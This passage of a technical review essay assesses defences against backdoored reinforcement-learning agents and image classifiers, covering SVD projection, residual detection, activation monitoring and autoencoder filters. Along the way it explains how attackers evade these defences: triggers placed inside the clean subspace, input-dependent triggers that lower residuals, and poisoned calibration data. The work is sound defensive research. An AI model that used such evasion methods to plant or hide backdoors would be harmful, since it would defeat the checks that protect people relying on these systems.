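In the abstract, Bharti and colleagues shorten the requirement to O(D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)), omitting the gap, L, B and d. If the defender keeps a fixed proportion of the dimensions, d grows with D, so the full requirement grows as D² even if nothing else changes.

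The proof may also overstate the number of samples needed, because the Davis–Kahan bound allows for the worst possible error in the matrix. Tran and Vu (2025) prove a tighter bound for errors uncorrelated with the matrix in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*. Nobody seems to have applied their result to backdoors.

### How much the bound guarantees

A return can't fall by more than the largest possible return, so a bound above that value gives no information. The approximation error is below it only if

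L · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) < 1 − γ

The table shows this limit for three discount factors. The last column gives the factor 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) in the sample requirement when ε is 10% of the largest return.

| Discount factor | Largest return | Limit on L × √(discarded variance) | Factor in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 10⁴ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10⁸ |

The limit is strict even in the three-dimensional example. The discarded variance is 0.01, so projection typically moves clean inputs by about 0.1. Suppose the trigger (0, 0, 5) makes the policy switch from choosing one action with certainty to choosing another with certainty. Then L is at least 2/5 = 0.4. With γ = 0.99, the approximation error is at least 0.4 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 400, which is four times the largest possible return. The bound is therefore useless, even though the projection deletes the trigger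 and hardly changes the clean inputs. With γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives an error of at least 4, and the largest possible return is 10.

More generally, with γ = 0.99 the bound can only be informative against such a trigger if clean states typically lie closer to the subspace than 1/200 of the trigger's length. The requirement may be stricter, because L must also be large enough for any quick changes of action the policy needs between similar clean states. In Breakout, for example, a ball a few pixels further left may require the opposite move.

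Some experiments give a rough idea of realistic values for L. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained Pong-playing agents with built-in limits on how fast their outputs could change. A limit of 5 hurt the agents' play, possibly because they needed more training. With a limit of 10, an agent played well and lost only under noise heavy enough to trouble a human player. They measured output changes differently from Bharti and colleagues, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But if L were 10 and γ were 0.99, the total discarded variance would have to be below one millionth.

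An ordinary network has no such limit built in, and computing its L exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked lower and upper estimates of L during training. In one small network, both grew more than 60-fold. For ResNet50, a widely used image network, the upper estimate was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower one. A guarantee needs an upper estimate, and one that large makes the bound meaningless. In the backdoor setting, the attacker trains the network and has no reason to keep L small.

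The estimation error is even harder to control. In the Breakout experiment, D is 28,224 and d is about 20,000. If γ is 0.99 and the defender accepts an estimation error of 10, the factors d, D and 10⁶ multiply to about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ samples. The remaining factors probably don't lower this number, since K and λ₁/g are each at least 1, and BL is at least about 2 if the attacker reverses an action the policy was certain to take at every step. Bharti and colleagues used tens of thousands of samples, roughly ten orders of magnitude too few unless the constant c is tiny.

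The theorem is still correct. It gives a sufficient condition, so a defence can work well without meeting it. The theorem is useful to a defender mainly because it identifies three things that can go wrong: too much clean variation outside the subspace, a small eigengap, and a policy that reacts sharply to small changes. The numerical value of the bound is unlikely to reassure anyone about a real network.

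### The two Atari experiments

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games, for which they trained the backdoored policies themselves.

The first is the boxing game from the earlier example, where the trigger is in an unused byte. The state consists of 32 bytes, 8 bytes of memory from each of the last four time steps, and the agent has 18 actions. When the trigger appears, the agent walks up to its opponent and lets itself be beaten. The defender keeps 24 of the 32 dimensions.

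In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The state is a stack of the last four screens, each 84 by 84 pixels, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. The trigger is a 6 by 6 pixel square near the top left of the arena. When it appears, the agent stops moving and quickly loses its lives.

Bharti and colleagues varied the sample size n from 1 to 24 in the boxing game and from 2,048 to 36,864 in Breakout. For each n, they ran four independent trials and averaged the returns from five games in each. In both games, the sanitised agent's return under attack increased with n until it matched the backdoored agent's return without a trigger. Twenty games per setting is few, but the difference between the attacked agent and the fully sanitised one was large.

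The defence needs so many samples because n states span at most n directions, so estimating a 20,000-dimensional subspace takes at least 20,000 states. In the boxing game, a subspace fitted to a single clean state would already delete the trigger, because the unused byte is zero in every clean state and therefore in every direction along which the sample varies. Further samples only stop the projection from deleting clean information that the policy needs. The experiment therefore doesn't test the kind of error that the Davis–Kahan theorem bounds, where a tilted subspace lets part of the trigger through.

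Both triggers also lie where the defence can remove them. The boxing trigger is entirely outside the clean subspace. Bharti and colleagues don't report what fraction of the Breakout patch lies outside the subspace, but their pictures show the projection removing the patch, so most of it must lie in directions where clean screens hardly vary. Projection might not remove a trigger elsewhere, because the Breakout subspace contains about 71% of all dimensions (20,000 of 28,224). A random pattern would keep about 84% of its length on average after projection (0.84² ≈ 0.71). The defence works in Breakout because of where the patch is, and it would not remove most patterns that an attacker could draw on the screen.

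Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, also tested the Breakout defence. With 32,768 samples and D = 20,000 dimensions, it neutralised a simple white square but not a trigger they had designed to look like part of the game. They report that the defence took several days to run, longer than training the agent, which is awkward for a method meant for people who can't afford to train their own. Finding the SVD directions takes a number of operations that grows with D³, about 2 × 10¹³ here. A modern computer can do that in a few hours at most, so much of the time probably went on other things, such as playing games to collect samples. Each later step of play takes up to about 2D² operations, or 800 million.

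### Choosing the number of dimensions

Keeping more dimensions lowers the approximation error, which reaches zero at d = D, where the projection removes nothing. The theorem covers only triggers outside the subspace, so each added dimension reduces the set of covered attacks.

Bharti and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the subspace's dimension, d, with 40 samples in the boxing game and 32,768 in Breakout. In both games, the agent's return under attack fell when d was too small or too large. A subspace with too few dimensions loses information that the policy needs, while one with too many includes directions in which clean states don't vary, so part of the trigger may survive. The variance in those directions is practically zero, so their order is arbitrary. If a defender of the boxing agent kept four of the eight unused directions at random, about half of the trigger's squared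 length would remain on average.

A defender who has no triggered inputs to test against has to choose d from the clean variances. Bharti and colleagues plotted the singular values on a logarithmic scale and looked for the first steep drop, which came after dimension 24 in the boxing game and near dimension 20,000 in Breakout. In practice they kept every direction whose variance was at least 10⁻¹⁰.

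This cut-off keeps the approximation error low. In Breakout, about 8,200 discarded directions each have a variance below 10⁻¹⁰, so their total variance is below 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the approximation error is then less than about 9L, a bound that is informative if L is below 11. In the boxing game, the error is less than 0.3L. The approximation error can therefore be usefully bounded when the clean data have directions with almost no variation. When the variances decline smoothly, any choice of d either discards substantial variance or keeps most directions, and the eigengap is small in both cases.

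For their mobile-network defence, Uddin and colleagues instead propose cutting at the largest difference between consecutive singular values. This can cut far too early. If the singular values are 100, 40, 38, 36, 0.01 and 0.009, the largest difference is between the first and second, so the defender would keep only one direction. On a logarithmic scale, the steepest drop is after the fourth.

Uddin and colleagues found that the choice of d hardly mattered in their experiments. They tested values from 4 to 80, and the sanitised agent's return was stable from about 10 upwards. Eight clean samples were enough for full recovery. But they had constructed the triggers for these tests by projecting a disturbance onto the orthogonal complement of the clean subspace, so the projection was bound to remove them almost entirely. The agent also has only two actions, one of which is always the harmful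 one, so it can do well even if the projection deletes most of the information in its input.

The agent also recovered completely when 10% of the data used to fit the subspace contained triggers, even though the fitted subspace differed from the clean one by an average angle of about 79 degrees. Davis and Kahan's theorem gives no guarantee of protection at such an angle. The most likely explanation is that this agent needs very little from its input to choose the harmless action, so the experiment can't show how accurately a defender must estimate the subspace when the task is harder.

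## What happens when the trigger lies inside the clean subspace?

A trigger that lies inside the clean subspace is unchanged by projection, so the backdoor still works. Such triggers are not hard to find, because the subspace contains far more than clean inputs. Suppose two clean screens of a game differ only in one object. A projection that reproduces both screens accurately also reproduces the difference between them, so it can't remove that object from any other screen, including screens where it never normally appears. SVD doesn't record which features of clean inputs occur together.

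An in-distribution trigger exploits this. Vyas and colleagues define it as a set of conditions that fits the data expected from the environment, almost never arises naturally, and can be brought about on purpose. Their example is ordinary traffic lights and road markings arranged in a way that suggests a nonexistent traffic rule.

### A missing brick in Breakout

For Breakout, Vyas and colleagues used a missing brick in the wall as the trigger. They say the game's mechanics practically rule out this particular gap, although gaps are common because the ball knocks bricks out. They trained the backdoor as Bharti and colleagues did, inserting the trigger at regular intervals and rewarding the agent for unsafe behaviour whenever it was present.

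They then repeated Bharti and colleagues' two Breakout experiments. When the trigger was a white square in the corner, projection with enough clean samples raised the agent's return above its level in normal play. With the missing brick as the trigger, the return didn't rise at any sample size. More clean data can't be expected to help, because it only improves the estimate of a subspace that already contains the trigger.

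In the second experiment, Vyas and colleagues fixed the sample at 32,768 screens and varied the number of dimensions up to 28,000. The return under attack changed little, apart from a small improvement above 25,000 dimensions. That improvement probably came from doing less damage to the rest of the screen rather than from removing the trigger, since projecting onto 28,000 of the 28,224 dimensions leaves almost any image nearly unchanged. A much smaller subspace might blur the gap, but it would also blur the other bricks and possibly the ball, so it doesn't look promising either.

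This evidence comes from one trigger in one game, and Vyas and colleagues didn't measure the trigger's off-subspace fraction. They infer that it lies inside the subspace from the agent's behaviour and from pictures in which the gap remains after projection. That inference seems safe, because bricks disappear all the time in clean play, so their pixels are among those that vary most.

### Looking at the agent's activations instead

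Vyas and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal response to a trigger may be unusual even if the trigger itself looks ordinary. They tested this in a different game, where the agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal by finding the gap in a randomly placed river of lava. The grid also contains three extra lava squares. When these line up with the river to form a cross, the backdoor makes the agent walk into the lava. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, the backdoored agent and an agent without a backdoor each succeeded about 95% of the time.

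To build the detector, Vyas and colleagues recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 trigger-free episodes and set a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. The detector counts activations outside these ranges and flags an episode if there are too many. The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised a false alarm on 3% of the others. The highest AUROC is 0.98 in the paper's results section but 0.96 in its introduction.

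These results are good for a method that needs so little computation, but they somewhat overstate its performance. Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of ranges with 80 alarm limits each and picked the best of the 720 versions by its score on episodes with the trigger, which a real defender doesn't have. They report an F1 score of 0.94, which is consistent with a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered episodes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of triggers caught and the share of alarms that are real. If only one episode in 100 contained the trigger, about 24% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

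It is also unclear how much of the unusual activity comes from the backdoor. In their statistical analysis, Vyas and colleagues compared activations when the trigger was in view with activations when the goal was in view, but any network would respond differently to a lava cross and a goal square because they are different images. Measuring how an agent without a backdoor responds to the lava cross would help to separate the two causes. Vyas and colleagues also did not try the detector in Breakout, so it can't be compared directly with projection on the same trigger. Unlike projection, the detector needs access to the network's internal activity.

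### Four attacks on a mobile-phone network

The most detailed measurements come from Uddin and colleagues' study of a mobile-phone network. Their agent reads measurements including data rates, error rates and signal strength, then chooses between a normal action and a harmful one, which incurs a penalty. They cut COLORAN, a collection of radio measurements, into 16,482 windows and used each window as one input.

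They adapted four published attacks, which differ in how they corrupt the agent's training:

- TrojDRL puts the trigger in every step of half the training episodes and rewards the harmful action there.
- SleeperNets puts the trigger in one continuous stretch of an episode and alters the stored rewards.
- BadRL poisons only the steps at which the choice of action makes the most difference.
- Q-Incept adds invented experiences to the store of past experience from which the agent learns.

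In each case the trigger makes the radio link look worse than it is, with lower data rates and more errors. The attacker computes a degraded version of the current window and uses the difference between the degraded window and the original as the trigger, so the trigger depends on the input.

In their first test, Uddin and colleagues removed the part of each trigger that lay inside the clean subspace, both when training the backdoor and when testing it. Without a defence, the agent's return fell from about 0.17 to as low as −4.7. Projection recovered 100% of the lost return for all four attacks, and the residual detected the triggers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00.

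Projection was bound to remove triggers built this way, so the recovery mostly shows that the agent behaves well on projected clean windows. The AUROC is a little more informative because it shows that these triggers stood out from the ordinary residuals, whereas a short trigger outside the subspace could have been lost among them.

An attacker has little apparent reason to restrict herself like this. She would have to know the defender's subspace, and she would be using that knowledge to make her trigger easier to remove. The test in which Uddin and colleagues left the degraded measurements unchanged is more realistic.

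### Recovery without the restriction

The table shows the results for the unrestricted triggers. The third column follows from the off-subspace fraction f, because a trigger keeps √(1 − f²) of its length after projection. The last two columns give the share of the lost return that each sanitiser recovered.

| Attack | Off-subspace fraction | Trigger length left after projection | Recovery with SVD projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
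|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 0.985 | 17% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SleeperNets | 0.674 | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 0.452 | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 0.360 | 93% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Projection works against BadRL but is close to useless against the other three attacks. The figure for SleeperNets is uncertain, although the defence fails on either reported value. Uddin and colleagues give 22.1% in two tables and 7.5% in a third, for what appears to be the same test, and don't explain the difference.

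With 20 of 160 dimensions in the subspace, a random pattern would have an off-subspace fraction of about 0.94, making it much easier to remove than three of these triggers. Their fractions are probably lower because clean data includes times when radio links get worse. Data rates then fall and errors rise together, and SVD keeps such joint changes because they account for much of the variation in clean data. A trigger that imitates a poor connection therefore lies mostly inside the clean subspace, even if the attacker knows nothing about SVD. Uddin and colleagues describe the BadRL trigger as a sparse patch, which is much less like the variation in clean data.

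They conclude that the off-subspace fraction is the "sole predictor" of recovery. Four points from one dataset can't establish that, especially as two of the four recoveries are practically zero. The attacks also differ in strength. BadRL, the attack that projection defeated, was the weakest, with an undefended return of about −2.2, against −4.6 to −4.8 for the others.

A more basic reason to doubt the claim is that the length of the remainder the agent receives after projection depends on the trigger's size as well as on the fraction. Suppose a backdoor activates when the remainder is longer than 1. A trigger of length 1 with a fraction of 0.36 leaves a remainder of 0.93, which is too short. A trigger of length 10 with a fraction of 0.985 leaves 1.7 and activates the backdoor, even though its higher fraction suggests it should be safer. The direction of the remainder matters too, since a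 backdoor may respond strongly to some measurements and ignore others. A high fraction therefore doesn't guarantee safety, although a low one is still a good warning sign.

### Why the residual stops working

For the unrestricted triggers, the AUROC of the residual was 0.62 for SleeperNets, 0.53 for TrojDRL and 0.52 for Q-Incept. For TrojDRL, triggered windows had a lower average residual than clean ones.

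To see how this can happen, let r be the part of a clean input that lies outside the subspace, and q the part of the trigger that lies outside it. The squared residual of the triggered input is

‖r + q‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r·q + ‖q‖²

If q is short compared with r, the last two terms are small and the residual barely changes. The trigger may still be very long, because its component inside the subspace doesn't appear in the formula. The detector then compares two nearly identical sets of numbers, so the AUROC is close to 0.5.

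If the attacker adds the same trigger to every input, the average squared residual rises by ‖q‖², because r averages to zero over the clean data and the middle term therefore does too. A fixed trigger can lower the residual of some inputs, but it cannot lower the average squared residual.

A trigger that depends on the input can lower the residual of every input. If the attacker moves every measurement halfway towards its mean μ, the trigger for an input s is −(s − μ)/2. Then q = −r/2, and every triggered input has exactly half the residual of its clean original, so a detector that flags large residuals will score it as more normal than the original.

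Something similar may have happened with TrojDRL. Radio link measurements fluctuate, partly outside a 20-dimensional subspace. If degrading the measurements also flattens them, the triggered window is smoother than the clean one and fits the subspace better. Uddin and colleagues say only that the trigger reduces the component outside the subspace, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. The AUROC could still be 0.53 even if triggered windows have a lower average residual, because a few clean windows with very large residuals could raise the clean average without affecting most of the pairwise comparisons.

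A defender could also flag inputs with unusually small residuals. This would help against an attacker who halves every deviation, but not when clean and triggered inputs have about the same range of residuals.

### The autoencoder and the classifier

The denoising autoencoder did far better on the same triggers. Uddin and colleagues trained it only on clean windows, and it recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the lost return. Also projecting its output onto the clean subspace made little difference, raising recovery from 94.7% to 96.9% for SleeperNets and lowering it from 96.0% to 93.8% for Q-Incept.

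Uddin and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness is in linear projection, not in sanitising the measurements. This is plausible, because clean windows may lie on a curved surface inside the flat subspace, like the circle in the plane discussed earlier. A combination of data rates and errors that never occurs in practice could then be in the subspace but off the surface, and a nonlinear autoencoder could move it onto the surface.

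But the normal action is always the right one in this task, so an agent would presumably also recover fully if a sanitiser gave it the average clean window every time. Uddin and colleagues didn't include such a baseline. Their result shows that the autoencoder's output doesn't activate these backdoors, but not that it keeps the information an agent would need if the right action varied with the state of the network.

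The triggers also weren't designed with the autoencoder in mind. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could look for degraded windows that it reproduces accurately. The high recovery therefore applies to attackers who don't know or don't care which sanitiser is in use.

The other encouraging result is that a small neural network distinguished clean from triggered windows with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four attacks, in episodes it hadn't trained on. Its inputs were features that Uddin and colleagues designed by hand, such as ratios between measurements, statistics of the window, and combinations that check whether the measurements are physically consistent. So triggered windows differ clearly from clean ones in ways that the residual doesn't capture.

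The user of a downloaded agent can't simply copy this detector, though, because the classifier was trained on both clean and triggered windows, and the user has no triggered ones. The detector also differs from the residual in its hand-designed features, its nonlinear model and its use of labelled attack examples. Uddin and colleagues credit the nonlinearity, but they don't report a linear classifier trained on the same labels, which might have done well too. It would be more useful to know whether someone could choose such features without having seen the attack. The checks on physical consistency look like the best candidates, because they rely on knowledge of radio links rather than triggers.

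### Triggers in the calibration data

A trigger can also enter the subspace because the calibration data contain it. Suppose an attacker adds the same trigger t to a fraction p of the calibration inputs. This increases the variance along t by p(1 − p)‖t‖², which is 0.09‖t‖² for p = 10%. If the increase is large enough, SVD treats the trigger as one of the main directions of clean variation.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the clean variances were 9, 4 and 0.01, and the defender kept two directions. Putting the trigger (0, 0, 5) into 10% of the calibration data adds 2.25 to the third variance, which stays below 4, so the defender keeps the same plane and projection removes the trigger. The trigger (0, 0, 7) adds 4.41, which raises the third variance above the second. The defender then keeps the third axis instead of the second, so projection preserves the trigger and deletes useful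 information. Long triggers, normally the easiest to detect, are therefore the most likely to get into the subspace. If only 1% of the calibration data contained the trigger, it would need a length of about 20 to have the same effect.

Uddin and colleagues tested this by putting triggers in 10% of the calibration windows. Recovery from the unrestricted BadRL attack, the only one that projection had defeated, fell from 99.9% to 0%. They explain that the subspace had absorbed the trigger's directions, as the variance argument predicts. Recovery from SleeperNets fell from 7.5% to 6.7%, and recovery from TrojDRL stayed at 0%.

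Two of the results fit less neatly. Recovery from Q-Incept rose from 0% to 33%, perhaps because the contaminated subspace happened to lose some of the clean directions that this trigger relied on. Uddin and colleagues don't discuss the rise. The BadRL result is also puzzling. As the previous section described, 10% contamination did no harm when the triggers were restricted to directions outside the clean subspace. But the BadRL trigger has an off-subspace fraction of 0.985, so this restriction hardly changes it. The two versions differ by an angle of about 10 degrees, yet recovery was 100% for the restricted version and 0% for the original.

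The undefended returns suggest that Uddin and colleagues used a different agent for each version, which may explain some of the contrast. The experiment is good evidence that triggers in the calibration data can disable the defence completely. But because they tried only one level of contamination, it gives little evidence of how much a defender can tolerate.

### Projection as a baseline for newer defences

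Two later papers compare projection with newer defences for reinforcement-learning agents. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors the agent's action probabilities. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers in a simulator and replans the agent's actions when it finds a match. Both teams tested projection on Atari games with a 3 by 3 pixel patch as the trigger, which projection should handle well. The table shows the average scores.

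| Source | Game | Clean, no defence | Clean, with projection | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | 114.1 | 428.9 |
| Yu and colleagues | Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | 141.2 | 825.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Pong | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.033 | 0.973 |
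| Chen and colleagues | Breakout | 22.93 | 21.46 | 16.25 | 21.46 |

The two papers appear to contradict each other. In *BehaviorGuard*, projection performs poorly, scoring 220.7 on triggered Breakout against 517.8 for the new defence. In *Plan2Cleanse*, projection scores highest of all the defences on both triggered games, slightly ahead of the new method's 0.950 and 20.50.

The *BehaviorGuard* scores, however, don't suggest that the trigger survived. In Breakout and Seaquest, the agent with projection does about equally well with and without the trigger, and in Space Invaders it does better with the trigger. But projection cut the agent's score in ordinary play by roughly half or more. This is what one would expect if the subspace had too few directions, because projection would then remove the patch along with things the agent needs.

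The amount of calibration data may explain this. In their timing experiment, Yu and colleagues collected data for projection from 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or at most 20,000 screens, many nearly identical. Bharti and colleagues needed more than that to fit a subspace of about 20,000 dimensions for Breakout. If Yu and colleagues used as little data in their main comparison as in the timing experiment, they tested projection with too few samples.

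Chen and colleagues used even fewer clean steps, 12,000, but their games were much shorter because they ended each Pong game after the first point and each Breakout game after 550 steps. An agent that scores 23 in Breakout has knocked out few bricks, so a small sample can cover its play much better than that of an agent that scores 445, which has played through many more states of the wall.

Their result also needs some caution because the attack on Breakout was mild, lowering the score only from 22.93 to 16.25. The scores with projection are also identical on clean and triggered games, including the standard deviations. Exact removal of the trigger could explain this if both tests used the same random seeds. But the scores of BIRD, a defence that changes the network itself, match in the same way, so each defence may have been evaluated only once.

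The timing experiment gives a better idea of how much time projection takes than the several days that Vyas and colleagues reported. Yu and colleagues needed 0.93 hours to fit the subspace and 1.29 hours to play 1,000 episodes with projection, compared with about 14 minutes without a defence. Play therefore took between five and six times as long with projection.

A third paper, *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), does not measure projection. Guo and Huang propose a detector that scores each step of play, and say that Bharti and colleagues' method can't be applied to their setting. The objection is reasonable for their attacks on two-player games, where the trigger is an opponent's behaviour. But they also tested patch triggers in three Atari games, where the residual would have given a score for every step.

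## Does an autoencoder trained on clean inputs disable triggers?

A denoising autoencoder stopped the mobile-phone triggers that SVD projection did not. Most tests of autoencoders use image classifiers, however, and their results are more mixed. An autoencoder trained only to reproduce clean images disables triggers on handwritten digits, but on small colour photographs it leaves many triggers working and makes the classifier less accurate. Later versions do much better, largely because the defender uses the classifier to help train them.

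### Printed digits as triggers

In their 2017 experiment, Liu and colleagues used MNIST's handwritten digits as clean images and the digit 4 in various computer fonts as the trigger. They trained ten backdoored classifiers, one for each label from 0 to 9 that an attacker might want a printed 4 to receive. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 99.2%.

The autoencoder had three hidden layers and was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. It reproduced handwritten digits well but distorted the printed 4s, some so badly that a person couldn't read them. Placing it in front of the classifiers reduced the attack success rate to 9.8% and average clean accuracy from 97.77% to 95.41%.

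The average attack success rate of 9.8% makes the defence look worse than it was. Even if the autoencoder had removed the backdoor's influence completely, the average would have been 10%, because all ten classifiers would have given a printed 4 the same label as a classifier without a backdoor, and that label would have been the attacker's target for exactly one of them. The backdoored classifiers agreed with the clean one in 96.8% of cases, so very little of the backdoor's influence can have remained.

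The autoencoder lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 2.36 points for the backdoored classifiers, but by only 1.00 point for a classifier without a backdoor. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but the autoencoder may have smoothed some handwritten digits until they looked printed and set off the backdoor.

They also tried retraining the classifiers on 12,000 clean digits, which reduced the attack success rate to 5.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. The lower success rate doesn't make retraining the better defence, because the rate would again have been 10% if the ten retrained classifiers had agreed on every printed 4. A rate of 5.9% means that some disagreement remained. Their decision-tree detector, which raised many false alarms, used one tree per digit and flagged an image when no tree recognised it. Both alternatives need labelled images, and retraining also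 needs access to the classifier's weights, whereas the autoencoder needs neither.

This was an easy test, though, because each trigger was a whole image from outside the clean data, so the autoencoder could disable the trigger even if it ruined the image. Most triggers are small changes to an ordinary image, like the yellow square on the stop sign. With these triggers, the autoencoder has to leave out the square and still reproduce the sign well enough for the car to stop.

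### Small triggers on photographs

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested an autoencoder against small triggers that change from one use to the next. The attacker trains a generator network together with the classifier. The generator turns random numbers and the attacker's target label into a small square pattern, which the attacker places at one of several positions in the image. Without a defence, the attack success rate was close to 100% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

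Salem and colleagues call their autoencoder a denoising mechanism, although they describe training it on clean images and don't mention adding noise. They report that it successfully defended the MNIST classifier and reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 4.8% and the attack success rate by 25%, so about three quarters of the triggers still worked.

One proposed explanation is that the detail in photographs makes both clean and triggered images hard to reconstruct. A handwritten digit consists of a few smooth strokes on a black background, so an autoencoder can reproduce digits without being able to reproduce a square of arbitrary pixels. To reproduce a frog or a lorry well enough for the classifier, it has to reproduce small areas of many colours and textures, which means it can also reproduce much of the trigger.

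Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the autoencoder did very little on photographs. Salem and colleagues added a border of four black pixels to each image and cut out a window of the original size at a random position. This lowered the attack success rate to 73.2% and clean accuracy by only 0.7%. Shifting the image by a few pixels therefore worked slightly better against the attack than the autoencoder did, and reduced clean accuracy much less. These triggers probably depend on their positions, because both clean accuracy and the attack success rate dropped sharply when Salem and colleagues tried to make the backdoor respond at every position.

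They also shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarged them again. The attack success rate fell further, to 66.5%, but clean accuracy fell by 15.9%.

### Why removing more of the trigger costs accuracy

An autoencoder with a more tightly constrained code discards more of the trigger but also more of the image. This trade-off is easiest to see in a variational autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder, which is trained to minimise the squared error plus β times the penalty on the code.

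Suppose the clean data are normally distributed with variance v along some SVD direction. If the autoencoder is to reproduce that direction with an average squared error of e, the smallest possible average penalty is ½ ln(v/e), a standard result of information theory. The direction then contributes

e + (β/2) ln(v/e)

to the loss, which is lowest at e = β/2. If v is below β/2, the autoencoder does best to drop the direction entirely. Otherwise it multiplies whatever lies along that direction by 1 − β/(2v) on average, whether it came from the clean image or from the trigger.

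In the earlier three-dimensional example, the clean variances were 9, 4 and 0.01 (13.01 in total), and the trigger (4, 0, −0.1) lay almost entirely inside the clean subspace. The table shows what happens to this trigger as β increases.

| β | Average squared error on clean inputs | Trigger's first coordinate after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 3.56 |
| 8 | 8.01 | 2.22 |
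| 16 | 12.01 | 0.44 |

To remove about nine tenths of this trigger, the autoencoder has to discard more than nine tenths of the clean variation. A trigger such as (0, 0, 5), however, disappears even at β = 0.2, with hardly any damage to clean inputs. Removing a trigger therefore badly damages clean inputs only if the trigger lies along directions in which clean images vary, as small patterns on photographs partly do.

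A nonlinear autoencoder can do better than this, as in the circle example. The defender can also try to make the autoencoder discard detail the classifier doesn't need.

### Training the autoencoder with the classifier

Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, do this with a variational autoencoder that they call a filter. For a clean image x with label y, the filter produces a new image x°, and training minimises

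−log p(y | x°) + λ₁‖x° − x‖ + λ₂ KL

Here p(y | x°) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label after filtering, and KL is the variational autoencoder's penalty on its code. Do and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.003. They call the method Variational Input Filtering.

The penalty limits how much information about the image the code can contain. Averaged over all images, it equals the mutual information between image and code (how much knowing one tells you about the other), plus a term that is zero when the codes together follow a standard normal distribution. Since the filter rebuilds the image from the code alone, its output can't contain any information about the image that the code lacks.

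For example, recording one feature with an error of a tenth of its usual spread adds about ln 10, or 2.3, to the penalty. Multiplied by 0.003, this is about 0.007. Training will include the feature only if doing so reduces the other two terms by more than that. A trigger never appears in the clean training images, so encoding it brings no benefit. The filter may still encode a trigger that resembles the features it records.

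The number of units in the code hardly matters in this design. The network that Do and colleagues adapt for CIFAR-10 encodes each image of 3,072 numbers as 8,192 numbers, so without the penalty it could in principle copy every image exactly, including any trigger.

Because of the term with the correct label, the defender needs labelled images and the classifier's weights, neither of which the 2017 autoencoder needed. Do and colleagues used 7,000 labelled images for MNIST and the same number for CIFAR-10. Training uses the weights to work out how each change to the filtered image would affect the classifier's answer.

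To see what the label term contributes, Do and colleagues also tested an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its inputs, as in the 2017 design. They tested it against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. The table compares this autoencoder with one that adds the label term but has no penalty on the code. GTSRB contains images of road signs, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

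| Images | Attack success rate, reconstruction only | Attack success rate, with the label term |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.85% | 4.82% |
| GTSRB | 62.33% | 9.83% |
| CelebA | 76.49% | 15.21% |

Plain reconstruction presumably fails here because a slightly warped photograph is so close to a normal one that the autoencoder reproduces the warp. According to Do and colleagues, the label term ensures that the filtered image can't harm the classifier even when it looks much like the original. That can't be the full explanation, because they apply the term only to clean images, which don't activate the backdoor.

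A more likely reason is that the filter learns to strengthen the features the classifier uses to recognise the correct class, and these then outweigh the trigger. If so, the filter acts as extra layers trained on clean labelled data, and using it resembles the retraining that Liu and colleagues tried.

### Training on invented triggers

A defender can also train a de-trigger autoencoder, which receives an image with the trigger and learns to return the clean original. But the defender has to know the trigger to train it.

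Knowing one trigger may not be enough either, because an attacker can have several that work. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks by a dishonest service that condenses a large training set into a few synthetic images, for instance the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 100. In the stronger attack, the service keeps adjusting the trigger while it produces the synthetic images, and earlier versions of the trigger still work. In one experiment, triggers from the 10th round of adjustment had a 100% success rate against a classifier trained on the images from the 400th. Liu, Li and colleagues say these spare triggers give the attack an advantage against de-trigger defences in particular, and conclude that none of the nine defences they tested effectively mitigates their attacks.

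Do and colleagues avoid the need for a known trigger by inventing triggers during training. Their second method, Adversarial Input Filtering, uses an ordinary autoencoder as the filter and trains it against a generator. The generator takes random noise and a randomly chosen class, and produces a pattern p and a mask m that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The triggered image is then

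x̃ = (1 − m)x + mp

with separate values for every pixel. The generator tries to make the classifier choose the given class both before and after filtering. The filter tries to turn x̃ back into x and to get the correct label from the classifier. The two networks take turns to train, so the filter keeps meeting triggers that its current version handles badly.

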